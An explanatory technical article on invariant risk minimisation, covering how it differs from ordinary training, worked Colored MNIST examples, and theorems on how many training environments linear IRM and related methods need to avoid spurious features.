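# Limits of invariant risk minimisation with finite data and few training environments

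## What invariant risk minimisation does and how it differs from ordinary training

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a way of training a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that the model keeps only the relationships that hold in all of them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed it to fix a common failure, in which a model does well on data that resembles its training set but badly once conditions change. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the training data and minimises the average loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct answers. Researchers still dispute whether IRM improves on ERM in practice. Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, wrote in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that there had been limited empirical evidence that it was a superior alternative.

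### Cows on beaches

The standard illustration is a thought experiment in which someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs show green pasture and most of the camel photographs show desert, so the network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". It then fails on a cow standing on a beach. Nobody seems to have trained this network, although Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, describe it as a real one. But Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed the same problem in a commercial image classifier, which recognised a cow on a pasture with a confidence of 0.99 and missed cows on a beach. They also measured the effect on photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. The error rate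 was 19.06% at locations that had appeared in training and 41.04% at new ones. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that newer models, which combine images and text, can still rely on the background when the object is absent or ambiguous.

IRM needs training data labelled by environment, meaning a source of data with its own distribution, such as one camera, one hospital or one country. Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show grass, and 90% of those from another. Grass is strongly linked to cows in both countries, but the strength of the link differs. A feature whose relationship with the label varies between environments, as grass does here, is called spurious. The shape of the animal is an invariant feature, because its relationship with the label is the same everywhere. Pooling the pictures without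 recording their country hides this difference. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that machine-learning practitioners routinely pool data in this way. For example, the compilers of MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits, shuffled together digits from different groups of writers, which discarded evidence of what was stable across the groups.

The aim is a predictor $f$ that does well even in the worst environment it might meet. Write $R^e(f)$ for its risk, or expected loss, in environment $e$. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of training environments together with every related environment that could arise. The out-of-distribution (OOD) risk is the highest risk anywhere in that set:

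$$\text{OOD risk of } f=\max_{e\in\mathcal{A}}R^e(f).$$

Nobody can compute this number from training data, so any method that aims at it has to assume something about how the unseen environments resemble the seen ones.

A small regression problem from the 2019 paper shows how demanding the worst case is. A cause $X_1$ produces the target $Y$, with some noise, and $Y$ produces a second measurement $X_2$, with noise of variance 1. The variance of $X_1$ and of the noise in $Y$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Least squares on both inputs gives $X_2$ a coefficient of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, and gives $X_1$ a coefficient below 0.1 in both. This fit is sensible if later environments resemble the training ones, but if one of them sets $X_2$ to a million regardless of $Y$, the predictions are worthless. The rule $\hat Y = X_1$ is the only one whose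 risk stays finite across all such interventions.

Minimising the loss in the worst training environment instead of the average doesn't stop the model from using $X_2$. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under standard regularity conditions, the solution is a stationary point of some reweighted average of the training risks, and in this example using $X_2$ still lowers every such average.

### From the two-level problem to IRMv1

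IRM splits the predictor into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. The method then looks for a representation on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

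Without the constraint, this is ERM with each environment given equal weight. For the usual losses (square loss and cross-entropy), the constraint means that inputs with the same value of $\Phi$ must have the same average label in every environment where that value occurs. A representation that keeps the grass violates the constraint because grass predicts "cow" more reliably in one country than in the other. The outer minimisation is also needed because, if cows and camels are equally common everywhere, a representation that discards all the information satisfies the constraint too, and only its high loss rules it out.

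The problem has two levels because each constraint contains a minimisation of its own, and that makes it very hard to solve for a neural network. IRMv1 is the practical version:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor, $w$ is a scalar fixed at 1, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training enforces invariance. When $\lambda=0$, the penalty disappears and the objective reduces to ERM.

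The penalty uses the gradient of the risk because it varies smoothly, whereas the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each environment jumps at the invariant representation. If $\Phi$ shrinks the spurious feature almost to zero, least squares compensates with a very large coefficient, so the distance grows as the representation approaches the invariant one and drops only when it gets there. Holding $w$ fixed stops training from shrinking $\Phi$ and enlarging $w$ by the same factor, which would push the penalty towards zero without changing any prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a scalar classifier can express every linear invariant predictor, so $w$ can be a single number in the linear case. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) stress in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* that training never updates $w$; the penalty acts only through the parameters of $\Phi$.

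If the gradient at $w=1$ is zero in an environment, the classifier is optimal there for a fixed $\Phi$. This is because, for square loss and cross-entropy, the risk is a convex function of the number $w$, and any point where a convex function is flat is a global minimum. Rescaling $\Phi$'s output therefore cannot lower the loss in that environment. For square loss, the gradient at $w=1$ is zero exactly when $\mathbb{E}[\Phi^2]=\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$.

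The IRMv1 test covers only rescaling, whereas the original problem lets $\bar w$ range over all functions. A predictor can therefore pass the IRMv1 test but fail the full one, and in some cases this gap makes IRMv1 perform worse than ERM.

### Three ways for a background to mislead

How IRM compares with ERM depends on how spurious features arise. Ahuja and colleagues distinguish three types of shift using causal diagrams, in which $X_1$ is the shape of an animal, $X_2$ is the background and $Y$ is the label. All three diagrams have an arrow from shape to label.

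In **covariate shift**, that is the only arrow to or from the label. No arrow connects the background to the label, and the two share no common cause. Environments contain different inputs, but the distribution of the label given the input stays the same.

**Confounding** occurs when a hidden variable affects both the label and the background, so the two are correlated even though neither causes the other.

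An **anti-causal feature** is one that the label causes. The diagram is a chain from shape to label to background, so the background is anti-causal. The second measurement in the regression example was also anti-causal.

When there is confounding or an anti-causal feature, the distribution of the label given the whole input can change between environments. ERM then fits a blend of the training environments' distributions, which may not match any of them.

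The 2019 paper by Arjovsky and colleagues attributes the green pastures to selection bias, since photographers happened to take most cow pictures in fields. Grunenwald and colleagues draw selection as a diagram in which label and background both point to a third variable, which decides whether an example enters the dataset. If the image fully determines the label, this kind of selection changes how often each combination of label and background appears, but not the correct label for any given image. This is covariate shift, and Ahuja and colleagues built a test set on this principle. If the labels are noisy, selection does change the probability of a label given the image. The cow example, taken literally, may therefore belong to the type of shift in which ERM is least likely to fail, provided that the training data includes at least some cows on sand. Arjovsky and colleagues more or less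 concede this in the dialogue between two fictional students that closes their paper, where one student observes that ERM has a great chance of succeeding when people label images in much the same way everywhere.

### Colored MNIST in two bits

Arjovsky and colleagues, who introduced IRM, demonstrated it on Colored MNIST, a set of MNIST digits tinted so that colour is a spurious feature of known strength. Each image gets the provisional label 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9. A random 25% of the labels are then flipped, so the digit predicts the final label at most 75% of the time. The colour, red or green, is based on the final label but disagrees with it in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Because the colour is generated from the label, it is an anti-causal feature. Arjovsky and colleagues reported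 that ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training but 17.1% in the test, well below chance. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A model given only greyscale images scored 73.0% in the test.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the problem to two bits, so every step can be worked by hand. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The digit bit $X_1$ equals $Y$ 75% of the time. The colour bit $X_2$ equals $Y$ 90% of the time in environment A and 80% in environment B. The two bits are independent given the label. The loss is $\tfrac12(\hat y-y)^2$, so the best prediction is the average of $Y$ given the predictor's inputs.

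ERM sees both bits and the pooled data, in which the colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. Take the input where both bits are $+1$. If the label is $+1$, both bits are correct, with probability $0.75\times0.85=0.6375$. If it is $-1$, both are wrong, with probability $0.25\times0.15=0.0375$. The average label is

$$\frac{0.6375-0.0375}{0.6375+0.0375}=0.889.$$

When the digit bit is $+1$ and the colour bit is $-1$, one of them must be wrong, and the same calculation gives

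$$\frac{0.75\times0.15-0.25\times0.85}{0.75\times0.15+0.25\times0.85}=-0.308.$$

The other two predictions are mirror images. Repeating the sum with 90% and 80% in place of 85% gives the best prediction for each environment on its own:

| Digit bit | Colour bit | Best in A | Best in B | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.929 | 0.846 | 0.889 | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.500 | −0.143 | −0.308 | 0.5 |
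| −1 | +1 | 0.500 | 0.143 | 0.308 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.929 | −0.846 | −0.889 | −0.5 |

ERM's prediction always has the sign of the colour bit. When the bits disagree, it goes with the colour.

IRM's answer follows from the columns for A and B. They differ in every row, so a representation that singles out any one of the four inputs breaks the constraint. It has to merge them, either into two pairs or into one group of four. Pairing by colour fails, because the average label given a colour of $+1$ is 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B. Pairing by whether the two bits match gives an average of zero in both environments, as does merging everything, and the result is a predictor that always outputs 0. Pairing by digit gives $0.75-0.25=0.5$ in both. That leaves two candidates: predict 0 throughout, at a loss of 0.5, or predict half the digit bit, at a loss of

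$$\tfrac12\left[0.75\,(1-0.5)^2+0.25\,(1+0.5)^2\right]=0.375.$$

IRM selects the predictor with the lower loss. This looks like a poor choice on the training environments, where ERM's losses are only 0.167 and 0.269.

Now reverse the colour, so that it agrees with the label 10% of the time. ERM's sign still follows the colour, and it is wrong in 90% of cases. For its loss, suppose the label is $+1$ (the case of $-1$ is symmetrical). Both bits are right with probability 0.075, only the digit is right with probability 0.675, only the colour with 0.025, and neither with 0.225. Hence

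$$\tfrac12\left[0.075\,(0.111)^2+0.675\,(1.308)^2+0.025\,(0.692)^2+0.225\,(1.889)^2\right]=0.985.$$

Always predicting 0 would have cost 0.5. IRM's loss is still 0.375, because its predictor never used the colour.

In this example, the outputs of ERM's predictor are slightly too small for environment A, where multiplying them by 1.07 would reduce the loss, and slightly too large for B, where the best multiplier is 0.92. The gradients at $w=1$ are $-0.042$ for A and $+0.042$ for B. They cancel in the pooled data, so ERM leaves the predictor unchanged. The IRMv1 penalty detects these scaling errors because it squares the gradients before adding them, but the sum is only about 0.0036. ERM's predictor has a total training loss of 0.436, against 0.75 for the invariant one, so IRMv1 scores the invariant predictor better only when $\lambda$ exceeds roughly 87. A smaller penalty weight would leave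 the colour in use. Kamath and colleagues found that when the gradients are held at exactly zero, the scalar version selects the same predictor as full IRM in this example.

### Environments, samples and the type of shift

IRM succeeds in this example because the number of environments, the number of samples and the type of shift are all favourable.

The two environments differ in how often the colour agrees with the label, and IRM relies on that difference. If the colour had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both, no test could have told it apart from the digit, and Grunenwald and colleagues note that IRM then reduces to ERM. Adding more environments with the same rate of agreement would not help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right nuisance factors. With many spurious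 features, two environments may be too few even if they do differ. The guarantee that Arjovsky and colleagues proved for linear models requires the number of environments to grow with the size of the problem, although two were often enough in their experiments.

The calculation also used exact probabilities, which amounts to unlimited data. With 1,000 images per environment, the digit's observed rate of agreement would typically differ from 75% by about 1.4 percentage points, and by a different amount in each environment, so the invariant feature would no longer look perfectly invariant. This variation is tolerable when the colour's reliability differs by ten points between environments, but much less so when it differs by one or two. Lopez-Paz calls the problem "doubly underspecified" because a learner sees only some of the environments and only finitely many examples from each.

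The colour was anti-causal, so ERM would have kept using it with any amount of data. Under covariate shift, ERM and IRM converge on the same predictor as the data grows, so the invariance constraint has no bias to remove. This holds if the model class contains that predictor and the environments cover the same inputs.

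## How many training environments the linear theory requires

With unlimited data in every environment, there is no sampling noise, and only the number of environments limits what IRM can learn. For linear models, the number required depends mainly on how many dimensions the spurious features occupy. When the data are high-dimensional, it can far exceed the number of environments available, such as hospitals or cameras.

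### Linear general position

Arjovsky and colleagues proved the first bound, for regression. In their setting, the target depends on hidden invariant features $Z_1$ through a fixed linear rule, $Y=\gamma\cdot Z_1+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$. The spurious features $Z_2$ may correlate with the noise in any way, and differently in each environment. The learner receives only $X$, which consists of $n$ linear mixtures of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, but some linear map recovers $Z_1$ from $X$. So some coefficient vector $\beta$ satisfies $\beta\cdot X=\gamma\cdot Z_1$, and IRM should find this predictor.

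A linear representation is an $n\times n$ matrix $\Phi$, and its rank $r$ is the number of independent features it keeps. Suppose that one classifier $w$ on top of $\Phi$ is optimal in every training environment. The theorem guarantees that it is also optimal in every other environment if the number of training environments $E$ satisfies

$$E>n-r+\frac{n}{r}$$

and the environments lie in "linear general position", which is a condition on their diversity.

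The proof is short. Let $v=\Phi^\top w$ be the coefficients of the whole predictor. For least squares, $w$ is optimal in environment $e$ exactly when $\Phi q_e=0$, where

$$q_e=\mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top](v-\beta)-\mathbb{E}_e[X\varepsilon].$$

Each environment therefore adds one more vector that $\Phi$ must send to zero. But a matrix of rank $r$ sends only an $(n-r)$-dimensional space to zero. Linear general position means that, for every $v$ other than $\beta$, the vectors $q_e$ span more than $n-r$ dimensions. $\Phi$ cannot send them all to zero in that case, so $v$ must equal $\beta$.

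For a single fixed $v$, $n-r+1$ environments would usually be enough. The bound is higher because the condition has to hold for every $v$, and the $n$ coordinates of $v$ might be chosen so that the vectors $q_e$ span only $n-r$ dimensions. For $E$ vectors, this requires $r(E-n+r)$ independent equations to hold. If that number exceeds $n$, generally no choice of $v$ satisfies them all, and rearranging $r(E-n+r)>n$ gives the bound $E>n-r+n/r$.

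For $n=10$ inputs and a representation of rank 1, the bound is $10-1+10=19$, so the theorem requires at least 20 environments. Higher ranks require fewer, with at least 8 for rank 5 and at least 3 for rank 9. The theorem can also apply to IRMv1 with a higher rank, even though its scalar classifier suggests rank 1, if the same predictor factors through a representation of that higher rank.

Arjovsky and colleagues showed that linear general position fails only on a set of measure zero, so environments with randomly chosen statistics would satisfy it. Splitting one dataset at random into two environments would not satisfy it, because both halves share a distribution.

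*Invariant Risk Minimization* also calls its theorem pessimistic. One of its simulations had 20 inputs, half of them spurious, for which the formula with $r=10$ requires at least 13 environments. The simulation used three, one of them to choose the penalty weight, and the paper reports that IRM estimated the coefficients more accurately than ERM in all eight variants. Its Colored MNIST experiment used two training environments. The paper's explanation is that in such problems the average label given $\Phi(X)$ cannot match across even two environments unless $\Phi$ has isolated the invariant features. It leaves open which problems have this property.

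### A threshold at the number of spurious dimensions

The 2019 theorem gives a sufficient number of environments but does not establish what happens with fewer. It also assumes a representation of rank $r$ without showing that IRM would select one. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) addressed both gaps for classification in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*.

In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ with probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise. Given the label, the features are Gaussian:

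$$z_c\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The model has $d_c$ invariant features $z_c$, whose mean and variance are the same in every environment, and $d_e$ spurious features $z_e$, whose mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment. The learner sees an invertible linear mixture of the two. The optimal invariant predictor applies the coefficients $2\mu_c/\sigma_c^2$ to $z_c$ and ignores $z_e$.

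Rosenfeld and colleagues proved two results about the original IRM problem, with its constraint enforced exactly:

- If $E>d_e$, and the environments meet two non-degeneracy conditions, every linear representation that satisfies the constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features.
- If $E\le d_e$ and the spurious means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features, and has a strictly lower training risk than the optimal invariant predictor.

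They conclude that IRM recovers the optimal invariant predictor if and only if $E>d_e$. For comparison, a representation that keeps exactly the invariant features has rank $d_c$. If $n=d_c+d_e$, the bound of Arjovsky and colleagues becomes $E>d_e+1+d_e/d_c$. (Rosenfeld and colleagues print it without the 1.) For ten inputs, the smallest sufficient numbers are:

| Invariant dimensions | Spurious dimensions | Arjovsky and colleagues | Rosenfeld and colleagues |
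|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The newer threshold is lower, especially when there are few invariant features, but it still rises by one environment for each added spurious dimension. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more spurious dimensions than environments, so they consider $E>d_e$ unlikely in practice.

They tested the threshold on simulated data with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy. The spurious features allowed 99.8% until the test data reversed their means. With up to six training environments, IRM mostly behaved like ERM and failed under the reversal, although it occasionally found the invariant solution with exactly six. With seven or more, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor, but training often collapsed to the ERM solution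 unless they tuned the penalty weight and learning rate carefully.

### A spurious direction with the same coefficient everywhere

IRM fails below the threshold because the best coefficient for a Gaussian feature depends only on the ratio of its mean to its variance. Suppose a single number $s$ is Gaussian with mean $ym$ and variance $\tau^2$ given the label $y$. Then the log-odds of the label are $2ms/\tau^2$ plus a constant, so the best coefficient for $s$ is $2m/\tau^2$. If $m$ and $\tau^2$ grow in proportion from one environment to the next, this coefficient stays the same and the IRM constraint holds, even though the distribution of $s$ has changed.

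To exploit this, take a unit vector $p$ and let $s=p\cdot z_e$. In environment $e$, $s$ has mean $y\,(p\cdot\mu_e)$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. The best coefficient is therefore the same everywhere if some constant $\tilde\mu$ satisfies

$$p\cdot\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\quad\text{for every training environment } e.$$

This is a system of $E$ linear equations in the $d_e$ coordinates of $p$ (the length of $p$ fixes $\tilde\mu$). If the means are independent and $E\le d_e$, it has a solution.

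Suppose there are two spurious dimensions and two environments. Environment A has spurious mean $(2,0)$ and variance 1, and environment B has spurious mean $(0,2)$ and variance 2. The equations are $2p_1=\tilde\mu$ and $2p_2=2\tilde\mu$, so $p_2=2p_1$. Scaling $p$ to unit length gives $p=(0.447,\ 0.894)$ and $\tilde\mu=0.894$. In A, $s$ has mean 0.894 and variance 1, so the best coefficient is $2\times0.894/1=1.789$. In B, $s$ has mean 1.789 and variance 2, so the best coefficient is the same, $2\times1.789/2=1.789$.

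Now add a third environment, C, with spurious mean $(-2,0)$ and variance 1. There $s$ has mean $-0.894$, so the best coefficient is $-1.789$ and the predictor learned from A and B points the wrong way. Suppose also that there is one invariant feature, with mean 0.5 and variance 1, and that the classes are balanced. The accuracies are:

| Predictor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature only | 69% | 69% | 69% |
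| Spurious direction $p$ only | 81% | 90% | 19% |
| Both | 85% | 91% | 30% |

All three predictors satisfy the IRM constraint in A and B. The outer minimisation then favours the two that use $p$ over the invariant one, because they have lower training risk.

The middle row is an instance of a separate theorem. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, when $E\le d_e$ and the means are independent, a predictor that uses only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor. This happens in every environment where

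$$\sigma_e\tilde\mu>\frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\,\sigma_e\tilde\mu\,\frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c}\ge|\beta_0|,$$

where $\beta_0=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ measures how unbalanced the classes are. The quantity $\sigma_e\tilde\mu$ is the signal-to-noise ratio of the spurious direction, and $\|\mu_c\|/\sigma_c$ is that of the invariant features. In the example the spurious ratio is 0.894 in A and 1.265 in B, against 0.5 for the invariant feature, and $\beta_0$ is zero.

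This means that IRM can rely substantially on spurious features when the number of environments is below the threshold. In simulations by Rosenfeld and colleagues, the first inequality held until the number of environments reached roughly $d_e-d_c$.

Adding C to the training set rules out $p$, because no single coefficient is optimal in all three environments. In general, with fewer than $d_e$ environments there is a multidimensional space of usable spurious directions. Each new environment removes one dimension, until a single direction is left at $E=d_e$.

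### The case of one environment above the threshold

The example with C has $E=3$ and $d_e=2$, just past the threshold, and at this point the theorem has a gap. One of its two non-degeneracy conditions concerns the means: none may be a weighted average of the others, where the weights sum to one but may be negative. The other concerns the variances. Whenever the mean of environment $a$ is a combination of the other means with coefficients $\alpha_i$, one computes

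$$\frac{\sigma_a^2-\sum_i\alpha_i\sigma_i^2}{1-\sum_i\alpha_i},$$

and this ratio must take different values for at least two environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe both conditions as mild and say that they fail only on a set of measure zero.

With exactly $d_e+1$ environments, the variance condition can never hold, so the guarantee actually requires at least $d_e+2$. With $d_e+1$, the means satisfy only one linear relation. Solving that relation for a different mean multiplies the numerator and denominator of the ratio by the same factor, so the ratio is the same in every environment.

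IRM can fail with $d_e+1$ training environments. For example, suppose the invariant feature $z_c$ has mean 1 and variance 1 in both environments, while the spurious feature $z_e$ has mean 1 and variance 1 in the first and mean 1.5 and variance 2 in the second. The combination $s=2.414\,z_c+z_e$ then has mean 3.414 and variance 6.828 in the first environment, and mean 3.914 and variance 7.828 in the second. The variance is twice the mean in both, so the best coefficient on $s$ is 1 in both and $s$ satisfies the IRM constraint. It classifies 90% and 92% of examples correctly, against 84% for the invariant feature, so IRM would not select the invariant predictor. Combining the features gives the representation one more degree of freedom than the search for $p$ alone.

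None of this changes the result much. If the spurious variance is the same in all environments, $d_e+1$ environments are enough. They are also enough in the example with A, B and C, where a harmful blend would exist only if the invariant features had a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 4, and so could classify almost every example on their own. But the "if and only if" should be replaced with a weaker statement that $d_e$ environments or fewer are never enough, $d_e+1$ are sometimes enough, and $d_e+2$ or more are almost always enough.

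### Why two environments are enough for two bits

Kamath and colleagues reached what looks like a much more optimistic result. In their two-bit version of Colored MNIST, any two distinct environments are enough. Every predictor that is invariant across those two is invariant across the whole family of environments in which only the colour's reliability changes. This holds for the full IRM constraint and for the scalar version behind IRMv1. (It does not follow that the scalar version selects a good predictor from the invariant ones.)

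The two results are compatible. The two-bit problem has a single spurious dimension, the colour, so two environments exceed $d_e=1$. The boundary problem does not arise because only the colour's reliability changes between environments. In the Gaussian model, the mean and the variance can both change, and the harmful blend occurs only when both do.

Kamath and colleagues also proved a more general theorem that does not involve the number of spurious dimensions. It covers families of environments in which a parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of each combination of input and label. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many inputs and labels, and that these probabilities are analytic functions of $\theta$, meaning that a convergent power series describes them around every point. Under these assumptions, almost any two training environments are enough for full IRM, in the sense that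 every invariance found in them holds across the family.

Finitely many inputs allow only finitely many representations. Two bits give four possible inputs, which can be sorted into groups in 15 ways. For each grouping, the average label within a group is an analytic function of $\theta$. Such a function is either constant or takes the same value at two randomly chosen points with probability zero. If a grouping is not invariant, the average label in at least one of its groups therefore differs between almost any two environments.

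The Gaussian model is harder because continuous data has infinitely many linear representations. A coincidence between two environments is unlikely in any given direction, but one can search all directions for one where it happens, which is how $p$ arises. The theorem of Kamath and colleagues is correspondingly weaker when there are infinitely many inputs, because its proof then requires the training environments to fill a set of positive measure, which means uncountably many of them. For the scalar version of IRM, the proof requires this even with finitely many inputs.

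Whether the family of environments is analytic in $\theta$ also matters. Kamath and colleagues constructed a family that varies continuously with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, but training on every environment with $\theta$ below $\tfrac14$ still leaves predictors that look invariant and are not. This is possible because a continuous family can behave differently outside the training range, whereas behaviour on any interval determines an analytic family everywhere.

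### Methods that need fewer environments

The IRM constraint applies only to the average label given the representation. In the Gaussian model, the distribution of the invariant features given the label is also the same in every environment. Several methods use this additional invariance and need fewer environments than IRM.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, proposed two algorithms that find the invariant features first and then run ERM on them. The first, ISR-Mean, computes the average input among positive examples in each environment. These averages differ only along spurious directions, so the directions in which they do not vary must be the invariant ones. ISR-Mean requires $d_e+1$ environments, no fewer than IRM's threshold, but it makes no assumption about variances, so the gap at $d_e+1$ does not affect it.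 It also avoids IRM's non-convex optimisation.

The second algorithm, ISR-Cov, needs only two environments, however many spurious dimensions there are. It compares covariances instead of averages. In environments A and B above, the positive examples have variances $(1,1,1)$ and $(1,2,2)$, where the first entry belongs to the invariant feature. The difference is $(0,1,1)$, and the zero identifies the invariant feature. These two environments, on which IRM fails, are therefore enough for ISR-Cov. Two is also the minimum for any method, because a single environment contains nothing that distinguishes invariant from spurious features.

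The extra assumption is that the spurious variance differs between at least two environments while the covariance of the invariant features, given the label, does not change. If the two spurious variances are close, noise from finite samples can hide which entries of the difference are zero. Wang and colleagues therefore also built a version that combines many pairs of environments.

The experiments tested ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov on synthetic problems with five invariant and five spurious dimensions and 10,000 samples per environment. ISR-Mean matched the optimal invariant predictor when there were more than five environments, and ISR-Cov matched it with two or more where the variances differed. On the tasks closest to the Gaussian model, IRMv1 needed more environments than ISR-Mean.

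Real images do not follow a linear Gaussian model, so the algorithms were applied to features from the hidden layers of trained networks, where the theorems offer no guarantee. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, ISR-Cov raised an ERM-trained network's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background from 62.9% to 82.5%. For a network trained with GroupDRO, a method that directly minimises the loss of the worst group, it raised this accuracy only from 90.8% to 91.0%.

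Having more classes also reduces the number of environments needed. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) showed that with $k$ classes about $d_e/k+1$ environments are enough, because each class provides its own set of averages. With 100 spurious dimensions and ten classes, that means 11 environments instead of 101. This assumes that the spurious averages of different classes and environments do not duplicate one another. The binary model above violates this assumption, since the averages of its two classes are mirror images. For regression, Wang and colleagues still needed $d_e+1$ environments, in a model where the invariant features determine the target without any noise.

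*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that spurious features all have the same variance within an environment. The spurious covariance matrices can be arbitrary, even adversarial, as long as each environment adds its own random perturbation. The invariant features must still have a fixed distribution given the label. Under these assumptions, the paper's algorithm recovers the optimal invariant predictor with high probability, and the number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically with $d_e$.

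The algorithm works in rounds. Each round uses a fresh batch of environments to look for the largest set of feature combinations whose covariance, given the label, is the same across the batch. All invariant features pass this test. Because the perturbations are random, at most about half of the remaining spurious dimensions also pass, so the number of rounds is about $\log_2 d_e$. The batches have to be separate because a spurious combination that happens to match in one batch is unlikely to match in the next. The batch size includes further logarithmic factors that the headline bound omits.

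Chen and colleagues checked that IRM does not benefit from the same random perturbations. With $E\le d_e$ and independent means, some purely spurious feature still has the same optimal coefficient in every training environment. ERM does no better in their model. When $E\le d_e$, any linear classifier that exceeds a certain accuracy in all the training environments is wrong at least half the time once the spurious means flip. They argue that the ERM solution will normally exceed that accuracy.

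Chen and colleagues also mention a simple algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments, but they call it "extremely brittle" because it depends so heavily on the data model. According to Wang and colleagues, it resembles ISR-Cov. The matching stage of the logarithmic method ignores how useful features are for predicting labels, and it would not have extracted informative features on a noisy version of MNIST. Chen and colleagues therefore tested only variants that train the classifier alongside the matching.

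All these reductions assume that the invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every environment, which IRM does not require. If two countries have different breeds of cow, the distribution of shapes among cows differs between them, although shape may predict "cow" equally well in both. The regression example that Arjovsky and colleagues used to motivate IRM also violates the assumption, because the variance of the cause $X_1$ differs between environments.

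### Settling for most environments

Another approach is to seek a guarantee that covers most new environments instead of all of them. Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2022) gave one in *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*, assuming that the training and test environments are drawn at random from one distribution. The data come from a linear causal model with $n$ variables besides the target, and each environment changes how some of those variables depend on their causes.

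A chain of variables shows how a guarantee for most environments differs from a guarantee for all. Each variable copies the one before it, and the target depends only on the last. In each environment, every link breaks with probability one half, which sets the next variable to zero. If at least one link is broken, the first variable carries no information about the target, so it looks like a harmless invariant feature. Only an environment with every link intact shows otherwise, and with 20 variables such an environment turns up about once in 500,000 draws. A guarantee for all environments would need a training set that includes it, but a guarantee for most can ignore it because the test environment is just as unlikely to be of that kind. The result of Kamath and colleagues for analytic families does not help here, since the links are either broken or intact and nothing varies smoothly.

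Parulekar and colleagues proved that, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{n^4+\log(1/\delta)}{\delta'}$$

training environments are enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every representation that is approximately invariant in training then stays so in all but a fraction $\delta'$ of new environments. For $n=10$ the first term alone is 10,000, compared with at most 20 environments under the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues. The gain is in the assumptions, since the environments need not lie in general position. The number becomes independent of $n$ only if the environments differ in a fixed set of $k$ variables. It then grows as $k^4$ if each environment sets those variables to constants. If each environment changes the strength of their causes instead, it grows as $d^{4k}$, where $d$ is the largest number of direct causes that any variable has.

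Parulekar and colleagues also do not show that the invariant representation IRM would select predicts well, because they do not minimise the training loss over the invariant representations. Assuming that all environments come from a single distribution gives up part of IRM's original aim of protecting against the worst environment. In a simulation with seven variables and 3 to 20 training environments, most of the approximately invariant feature sets stayed invariant in a large share of new environments from the same distribution. The share was lower when the new environments came from a different distribution, which randomly flipped the signs of causal effects.

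## Failures that remain with unlimited data

Flaws in the objective remain even when more data removes sampling noise and more environments make spurious features easier to detect. IRMv1 tests for a condition weaker than invariance. Even full IRM can pick the wrong one of two invariant predictors, and it barely constrains a non-linear model where the training data are sparse.

### Scalar, linear and full invariance

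IRMv1 compares the classifier only with rescaled versions of itself, while full IRM compares it with every other function of the representation. Kamath and colleagues use "scalar IRM" for the version that enforces the rescaling test exactly, which IRMv1 approaches as the penalty weight $\lambda$ grows. They also define linear IRM, in which the representation is a list of numbers and the competing classifiers are weighted sums of them.

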